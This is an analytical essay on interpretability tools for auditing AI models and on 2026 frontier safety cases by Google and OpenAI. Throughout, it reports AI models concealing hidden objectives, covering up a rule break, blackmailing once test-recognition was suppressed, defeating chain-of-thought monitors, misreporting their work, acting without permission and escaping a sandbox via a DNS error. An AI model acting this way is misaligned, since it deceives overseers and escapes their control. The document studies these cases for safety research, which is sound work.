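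In steering, researchers change a model's activations instead of reading them. For example, they record activations during honest and dishonest answers, subtract the dishonest average from the honest one, and add the difference to the activations while the model answers a new question. If the model becomes more honest, the added difference can affect honesty, but it may not be what makes the model honest in normal use.

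All four methods normally start from activations on particular prompts, so a search before release could miss the sabotage if no prompt contains the password. A probe can still raise an alarm once somebody uses the password. *AuditBench* cites research in which probes detected when a model with a planted trigger was defecting.

### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known demonstration of these methods is an experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a model to believe that the programs that score answers during training have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal this. Four teams who knew none of this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

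The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed.

The audit shows that access helps, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. The successful teams used autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases. A simple search of the data by meaning also worked well. The audit therefore supports giving assessors the training records at least as strongly as it supports giving them the weights.

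*AuditBench* compares the tools more directly, using 56 versions of an open model. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It did this 16 times for every combination of version and tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used activations. With each tool, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that made the target do something unusual, such as continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with supplied words.

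Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

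One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one version through conversation alone. When it was given autoencoder features about AI governance, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. But with two of the tools that only varied the prompts, it succeeded in 15.

These results may underrate interpretability. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it sometimes failed to use the right evidence when it had it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, an autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have made use of those features. The results may also overrate interpretability, because the researchers planted each behaviour by narrow training, which may leave clearer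 traces than misalignment that arises by accident.

This comparison doesn't measure how well behavioural tools detect models that underperform on purpose. In a separate auditing game that *AuditBench* cites, auditors who had no access to the models' internals couldn't identify such models, so an assessor may have to examine the internals to find them.

### Internal evidence of concealment

Anthropic has used several of these methods on Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from the model's system card. An early version inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. As it did this, features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" became active. An "activation verbalizer", which translates activations into sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup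 to avoid detection".

This evidence helps explain why a model acted as it did, which is often unclear from behaviour alone. A programmer may delete the same line to tidy up or to destroy evidence. But the researchers had already caught the model breaking a rule when they used its activations to work out why. Searching millions of harmless transcripts for a concealed motive is harder. And if the verbalizer is itself a neural network, nobody can fully explain why it produced those words.

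In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published another method, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They calculate how a tiny change in the activation *h* at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, and average the result over positions in a thousand prompts:

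*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*

Averaging removes effects specific to one context. To read a new activation, the method multiplies it by *J* and applies the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a ranked list of words.

The researchers tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged test in which the model learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens's lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to the last two, such as "simulation" and "mock". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

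An assessor with only the original runs would have recorded a perfect score. The experiment shows that this score depended partly on the model recognising the test, and more runs of the same test would not have revealed this. Recognising the test wasn't the model's only reason for refusing, because in most of the altered runs it still refused because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The 7% is not an estimate for real use, since no customer uses the altered model and removing the directions may have had other effects.

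Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues made. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which two words to look for. The same lists also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot", so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to notice that "reward" and "bias" were the words that mattered.

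It is also unclear what such words mean. In another experiment, the researchers studied a model at successive stages of training. Words like "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent on ordinary coding requests after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, but before it had practised any programming. So the lens may reflect what a model has read about as well as what it tends to do.

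### Plausible features from untrained networks

A network that has learned nothing should contain no interesting concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe when each feature was active. They scored each description by how well a model could use it to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

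In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. This can happen because a random network turns the word "wolf" into the same numbers each time the word appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "wolf". The description "active on the word wolf" is then accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. When the researchers gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

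Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers depended less on single words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. So trained networks do contain something that random ones lack, but a high score for the descriptions doesn't prove that an autoencoder has captured it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and handicapped the autoencoder instead. They held some of its parts at or near their random starting values, so that it could learn much less. It scored almost as well as a fully trained autoencoder on four standard measures:

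| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The autoencoders found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. If they have the same fault on real models, they are least likely to find a mechanism that operates once in a million prompts, which may be the one that a safety case most needs to exclude.

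Researchers at Google DeepMind became sceptical of autoencoders after trying to use them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some with kinds of disguise they had left out of the training examples. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the new disguises. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the real activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

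The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority but didn't call them useless. The autoencoders' features had revealed that harmful and harmless requests in the data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Without that discovery, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets.

### When an explanation is too attractive

When Mythos Preview had to delete some files and lacked the right tool, it emptied them instead. According to Transformer, a representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. That label summarises the kind of text on which the representation tends to be active, so it does not show that the model knew it was doing wrong or felt bad about it. The representation might also be active when a model reads about somebody else's guilt, or whenever a task goes slightly wrong.

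There are also many labels to choose from. In one of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 160 features are active on each token, which would mean 160,000 feature activations in a 1,000-token transcript. Assessors can probably find reassuring or sinister labels among them to support what they already believe about the model. Interpretability may therefore create more opportunities for confirmation bias.

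Interpretability could also revive the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil found to be stronger for devices with many visible parts. An assessor who has only test scores knows that they don't understand the mechanism, but one who has seen a neat diagram of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" may feel that they mostly do.

Researchers can fool themselves in the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on several tasks where they seemed promising and found that simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Good early results repeatedly misled them, but the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a simple method that could match the SAE.

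Their experience suggests checking whether a simpler method would have given the same answer. Heap and colleagues recommend another control, running the whole procedure on a random network. If it produces equally convincing explanations there, the original explanation is worth little.

A claim about causes needs a different comparison. Gurnee and colleagues identified the parts of a model that seemed to pass the lens's words from one position in the text to later ones. When they switched those parts off, the rate at which the model reported an idea they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen parts in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. Without that comparison, a critic could have said that any damage to the model would have lowered it.

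Assessors should also find out how often a suspicious feature is active when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 10% of the deletions under review are cover-ups, and that "concealment" is active in 90% of cover-ups and 30% of honest deletions. When the feature is active, the probability of a cover-up is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

The feature has raised the probability from 10% to 25%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. To measure the 30% fairly, the people examining the features should decide in advance which labels will count and should not know which transcripts contain misconduct.

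### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Assessors can read this chain of thought without special methods, and reading it is often the easiest way to find out why a model did something. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks monitoring it is currently an easier way to improve safety than interpretability. He reasons that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps, as people do in long division.

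But a model doesn't have to write down what it can work out silently. "Leverage" was among Sonnet 4.5's internal words before it wrote anything. Mythos Preview often represented internally that it might be in a test without writing this down. An incriminating chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence than an innocent one.

Written reasoning can also become less revealing from one model to the next. In 2026, for example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less trustworthy for monitoring than that of earlier models. This is a serious difference from design knowledge, because a chain of thought may become less informative as the model that writes it becomes more capable, while a wiring diagram doesn't become less accurate when the manufacturer fits a better engine.

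Some researchers already plan for losing the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. One reply to a post by Nanda says that the models most in need of control may well reason in an internal form that people can't read, and that the writer's research on controlling AI has mostly assumed nobody can monitor the chain of thought.

### Why it is hard to prove a negative

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) is the clearest statement of the sceptics' case. Nanda writes that he used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for this view is that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder.

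Nanda now thinks that interpretability, like behavioural testing, can't meet the standard this argument requires. Interpretability tools make errors, and networks pack many concepts into the same numbers, so researchers can't be very confident in their conclusions even when the model isn't deceptive. He suggests defining high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. When a reader cited a probe that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar conditions on new generations of models.

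Even a probe with 99% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In a million answers, it will catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Developers can still use such a probe to choose which answers to examine further, but they can't assume that a flagged answer is deceptive.

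Nanda mainly doubts that interpretability can show that a mechanism, such as one for deception, is absent from a model. Researchers who find such a mechanism can test it by steering the model and show it to others. But if they find none, they may have missed it, and they don't know whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure.

Readers of the post discussed one answer to this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from only the part they understood, and run that instead. The new system would have something like a design, and researchers would no longer have to prove that the original contained no dangerous mechanism, because they would have left out everything they couldn't explain. But one reader thought that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant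 to explain. Another objection was that an autoencoder's reconstruction could carry over things nobody had understood, for example in the exact sizes of the numbers.

Nanda isn't certain that the field will fail. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, and he still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said his team had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and turned to work it could test on practical safety problems. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring.

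An imperfect internal method can still be valuable if it finds flaws that behavioural tests miss. Suppose a model has passed its behavioural tests but still has a 2.5% chance of a serious flaw, including a 2.1% chance of one that it conceals. If an internal method would find half of the concealed flaws and none of the others, a clean result from it lowers the total to about 1.5%. Researchers would have to estimate that fraction by planting flaws, as they do for other audits, and *AuditBench* suggests that it could vary greatly with how the flaw arose.

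### What an assessor can do with these methods

An engineer can rule out a bomb-like explosion in a civil power reactor because the proportion of fissile uranium in its fuel is far too low. No interpretability result supports a comparable claim about a frontier model. The most promising route to one may be to find a bottleneck in the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues report that the representations their lens can read seem to carry much of a model's deliberate reasoning. Anthropic says that when researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. If all complicated scheming had to pass through them, assessors could monitor them without understanding the rest of the model, much as operators judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements.

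Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it does. They think sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the channel, just as people can do familiar things without thinking about them. The lens is also an approximation, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. An assessor who relied on the bottleneck would add another unproven assumption to the safety case.

The methods are somewhat better at supporting predictions about untested conditions. For example, the probe recognised harmful requests in new disguises. But its builders' only evidence that it would work on further unfamiliar requests was its success on others, which is behavioural evidence about the probe. An engineer who infers from tests at 10,000 and 30,000 feet that an autopilot will work at 20,000 can also cite the formula that applies at every height.

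Interpretability already gives assessors some of the help in choosing tests that a design would. Features about AI governance led an investigator to ask about regulation. The words "fake" and "fictional" led researchers to repeat the blackmail test while suppressing the model's recognition that it was a test. This revealed behaviour that the ordinary version had hidden. It matters little if such clues are often wrong, because a false clue wastes only the time needed to run another test. An assessor without clues may still do better by trying many varied prompts, as the investigator in *AuditBench* did.

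Interpretability is also useful for refuting safety claims, because a critic needs only one good counterexample. If a developer argued from 180 clean runs that Sonnet 4.5 had no tendency towards blackmail, the 13 attempts in the altered runs would be strong evidence against that claim. The critic wouldn't have to understand the rest of the model or show that the lens finds every hidden motive.

But a critic needs the model's weights to make this kind of reply, and outside assessors of a commercial model usually don't have them. The internal evidence about Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which built both models and decided what to publish. Like an aircraft's diagrams, interpretability can restrain confirmation bias only if developers let independent assessors use it themselves.

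## Do the safety documents of 2026 show these failures?

In the autumn of 2026, Google and OpenAI published detailed accounts of how they judge whether a frontier model is safe, and OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its work. If opacity makes safety cases more likely to fail, these documents should contain weaknesses that the companies could not have removed by better engineering or greater openness.

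One way to find the cause of a weakness is to ask what would remove it. If only an explanation of how the model works would remove it, the cause is opacity. If engineers could have removed it with methods they already had, the cause is missing engineering work. If the company could have removed it easily but had a commercial or legal reason not to, the cause is incentives. A weakness can have more than one cause.

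### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is a 217-page safety and security report on the company's new frontier model. Zvi's review, also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the executive summary, where Google says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching several danger thresholds. The model might significantly help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks, give them information that could lead to severe biological harm, or undermine human oversight.

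The threshold for undermining oversight concerns stealth and situational awareness, which Google DeepMind had said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. The company can no longer comfortably base a safety case on a model lacking such abilities. For Argon, it has to rely on safeguards and on how the model tends to behave.

Google's safeguards include filters on the training data, classifiers that check requests, and probes that read the model's activations. Monitors also read the model's chain of thought and its actions and alert a response team. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and avoids training the model against the monitors because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

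Zvi reports that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, which gives some protection against elaborate secret plans. But this result comes from one model, and nobody can tell from the weights whether the next one will show the same loss in performance.

Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and Zvi finds evidence on both sides about how much this affected the results. In one transcript he quotes, the model decides against hijacking a compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. A grader would presumably count this as a pass. Whether Argon would also refuse when it expected no research paper depends on why it refused, and because the network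 is opaque, more passes on the same test would not settle that.

Zvi's other complaints mostly have different causes. Google describes its safeguards vaguely to protect trade secrets, and gives some scores without enough information to interpret them. It also compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zvi thinks it chooses whichever makes Argon look better, most clearly in the sycophancy results.

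A choice like this can make a large difference. Suppose a new model beats each of two older models on 80% of measures, and the results against one are independent of the results against the other. If the developer picks the more flattering comparison every time, the new model will win on

1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.96

or 96% of them. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a measure on which the new model does badly will often go badly against both. Confirmation bias could lead someone to choose comparisons in this way, but so could an ordinary wish to advertise the product. Either way, Google could have prevented it by choosing one older model before it saw the results.

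Google seems to have improved on its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one respect. Outside reviewers had complained that the safety case didn't make clear which system it covered or where staff would use that system. The Argon report's assessment of loss-of-control risks has a section on its scope and about three pages on its key assumptions. Google didn't need to understand its models any better to add these.

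The same assessment is "holistic", meaning that Google runs a variety of tests and then judges the overall picture. Zvi sees a trend toward this approach at every major developer. He thinks it works if a company takes the spirit of its rules seriously and fails completely if the company only wants to look safe, though the decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him. Opacity partly explains the trend, since there is no accepted theory for combining a stealth score and a monitoring score into a probability of harm. But a company could still announce in advance which results would stop a release. Zvi complains that no developer is willing to make that commitment, and this unwillingness comes from incentives.

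### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes this explanation from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems.

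The cancellation counts against a strong version of the claim about confirmation bias. OpenAI had a commercial reason to explain the results away and could not settle the matter by consulting a design, but it accepted them. OpenAI already tested for such faults and could compare the results with those of the previous model, which helped. A fault that nobody had thought to measure would have been easier to overlook, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

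At about the same time, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express quotes the company's description of safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI models will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each advance in capability.

Emergent complexity is a problem for OpenAI because each new model may do things the last one didn't. This is not quite the same as opacity, since an opaque model that never changed would become more predictable as people used it. But opacity makes the problem much worse because, before training a new model, OpenAI can't work out what will change.

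Under the guidelines, developers should work on alignment, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, they should search the training data for tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop training if the rate reaches a set level. To improve containment, they should have models from the latest training runs attack the test environments and every service a model could reach, including any store of saved web pages. Monitors should watch the agents live, and developers should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter.

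According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI proposes that developers write a structured safety case before training starts. Under the proposal, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

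Many of these rules would have been useful before the July attack on Hugging Face. An automatic pause and systematic test attacks on connected services are ordinary precautions. OpenAI could have taken them earlier without any advance in interpretability, so they were missing because the engineering work had not been done.

The guidelines also call for dissents, in which people imagine before the run how it might go wrong. This directly counters confirmation bias, and the vetoes should help too. If three managers would each reject a bad safety case half the time, and they judged independently, one bad case in eight would get past all of them. The real share would probably be higher, because the managers will read the same document by the same team and all work for the company that wants to train the model.

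Opacity still limits the rule about models that recognise tests, because a model that recognises them silently could stay below the limit.

Zvi thinks that fully following the guidelines would put developers "miles ahead" of present practice. He doubts that the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and he worries about relying on lists of remaining risks, which can't include a risk nobody has thought of. He would also like an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. OpenAI could adopt this suggestion at once, and near misses would give it far more evidence than completed attacks, which ought to be rare.

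### From the sandbox to the office

The September guidelines cover only training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company handles a model from training to public release. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work before customers get it. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

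OpenAI says that in the first stage it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on restricting what the model can reach. It now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It trains its own models in sandboxes, on virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, within a network cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

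This is the approach Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for learned components, and it greatly reduces how much opacity matters. A safety case for the training stage is mostly about computer networks and permissions, which people designed and can inspect. When one of these barriers fails, engineers can usually find out why. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Somebody could have found the configuration error without knowing anything about the model, though the model's persistence may have been hard to predict.

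OpenAI has since described a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. A fast stop is useful if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. In the Hugging Face incident, staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack.

The argument becomes harder to make when employees start using the model. They may give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. At this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, live monitoring and controls in the surrounding software. So it relies more on alignment when the model can do more damage, even though it has said that it can't yet fully rely on alignment during training.

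That may be consistent, because a model may be better aligned at the end of training than in the middle, and a safety review comes between the two stages. But the review has to predict how the model will use access it has never had. Its evidence comes from sandbox tests, which the model may recognise as tests, and from earlier models, which may have behaved differently. OpenAI could improve the review by giving access in smaller steps and by testing with realistic copies of its own systems, but some uncertainty in the prediction would remain because the model is opaque.

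Monitoring has to catch what the review misses. OpenAI says it now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including all internal uses where a model has tools. It also measures "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes its plan to cheat in its reasoning is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. OpenAI therefore treats the quality of its evidence as something that can get worse from one model to the next.

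OpenAI went further on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the company's proposal that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity may indicate roughly how capable a model is, but a developer would need separate evidence about how well anyone can monitor it.

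OpenAI also said it wanted common rules because its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company that stops to examine a worrying result may fall behind one that doesn't. This incentive not to investigate would exist even if every model were transparent, but transparency would make it easier to show customers and regulators that a pause was necessary.

### Four outside assessors

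On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on their task, they may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff, according to an OpenAI list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table combines ITPro's account with the terms Zvi quotes.

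| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Free to set its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still to be agreed |
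| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to testing a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about detectable reasoning supports those about tests and internal use. If monitors noticed only one attempt in five, a model that had tried to subvert its safeguards three times would still have a 51% chance (0.8<sup>3</sup>) of a clean record.

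Apollo can read the records to check what training rewarded, which is an advantage over sending the model messages. But as emergent misalignment showed, Apollo can't be sure from the records what the model learned.

The publication rules limit OpenAI's control over what Apollo reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

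The rules on access drew more criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) METR wrote in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than METR proposed.

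None of the four can read OpenAI's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees help assessors find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

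OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. These are fair points about a first attempt, but they don't explain why the company promised more in September.

The restrictions result from incentives, although some of the secrecy is legitimate because OpenAI has trade secrets and stolen model weights could be dangerous. But the limits on conversation could hide the failures that an assessor can find without understanding the model. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one group of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders handling a related fault did not. Someone who could read both groups' messages might have connected the message board to the fault.

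Zvi adds that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This lack of checking was the weak point of the Nimrod case, whose independent adviser signed off on work it had not read. Goodfire will work most directly on opacity, but Zvi thinks its arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Better access would also leave assessors with more material than they could read. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An assessor who needs a second opaque system to study the first has reason to doubt both. With more time, the researchers could have read more of the material themselves,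 but not all of it.

### Engineering or science?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, divided the blame in a similar way when he resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay that Zvi quotes, he says that as far as he knows he never met a colleague there with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants developers to hire such people and to build in more redundancy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

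But Robinson also thinks alignment is a problem for science rather than engineering, because "we don't know how" to solve it. More staff and better procedures would not be enough. The table uses a similar distinction to sort the main weaknesses.

| Weakness | Main cause | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Argon may behave well because it recognises a test. | Opacity | A reliable way to find out why it behaved well |
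| OpenAI has to predict how a model will use access it has never had. | Opacity | Knowledge of which new situations the model will treat like familiar ones |
| Google and OpenAI rely on reasoning that a model may stop writing down. | Opacity | A way to read the model's reasoning without its cooperation |
| No fixed rule turns Google's test results into a decision. | Opacity and incentives | A theory that links scores to risk, or failing that, limits announced in advance |
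| A DNS error let a model in training reach the internet. | Missing engineering | A check of the network's configuration |
| Prevented attempts may not count as incidents. | Missing engineering | A wider definition |
| Google compares Argon with different older models. | Incentives | One comparison, chosen before the results |
| OpenAI limits whom assessors can talk to and what they can read. | Incentives | The access Altman promised |

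The companies could remedy half of these weaknesses within months. The weaknesses that the table attributes to opacity alone are harder to remedy and matter more, because they concern whether the model will behave safely when nobody is restricting it. The causes also reinforce one another. A flattering choice of comparison does more harm when scores are nearly all the evidence a reader has, and a network error is more serious when nobody knows what the model will do with the connection.

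### What the documents leave out

Published documents are poor evidence of how a company reached its decisions. A vague paragraph may summarise months of careful work that Google wants to keep from its competitors, or nobody may have done the work. OpenAI's guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, but OpenAI gives its safety case documentation to Transluce rather than publishing it. Readers can compare OpenAI's promises with one another, as critics did with Altman's, much more easily than they can check whether staff keep them.

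Motives are even harder to determine. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. A court may be able to test that allegation by examining internal messages. The published documents show that OpenAI had an incentive to hurry, but not how often it hurried as a result.

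The sorting probably also undercounts the effects of opacity. If Argon has a dangerous tendency that no test reveals, Google's report will read the same as if the tendency didn't exist, and critics will have nothing to object to.

The documents also don't show that these safety cases are worse than those for aircraft and reactors, many of which are confidential. Google's 217 pages gave Zvi far more to criticise than a shorter report would have, so the number of faults critics find depends partly on how much a company discloses. Apollo's reports could be a better test if they state which problems OpenAI's safety case missed, and whether Apollo found them in the training records, in conversations with staff or only by experimenting on the model.
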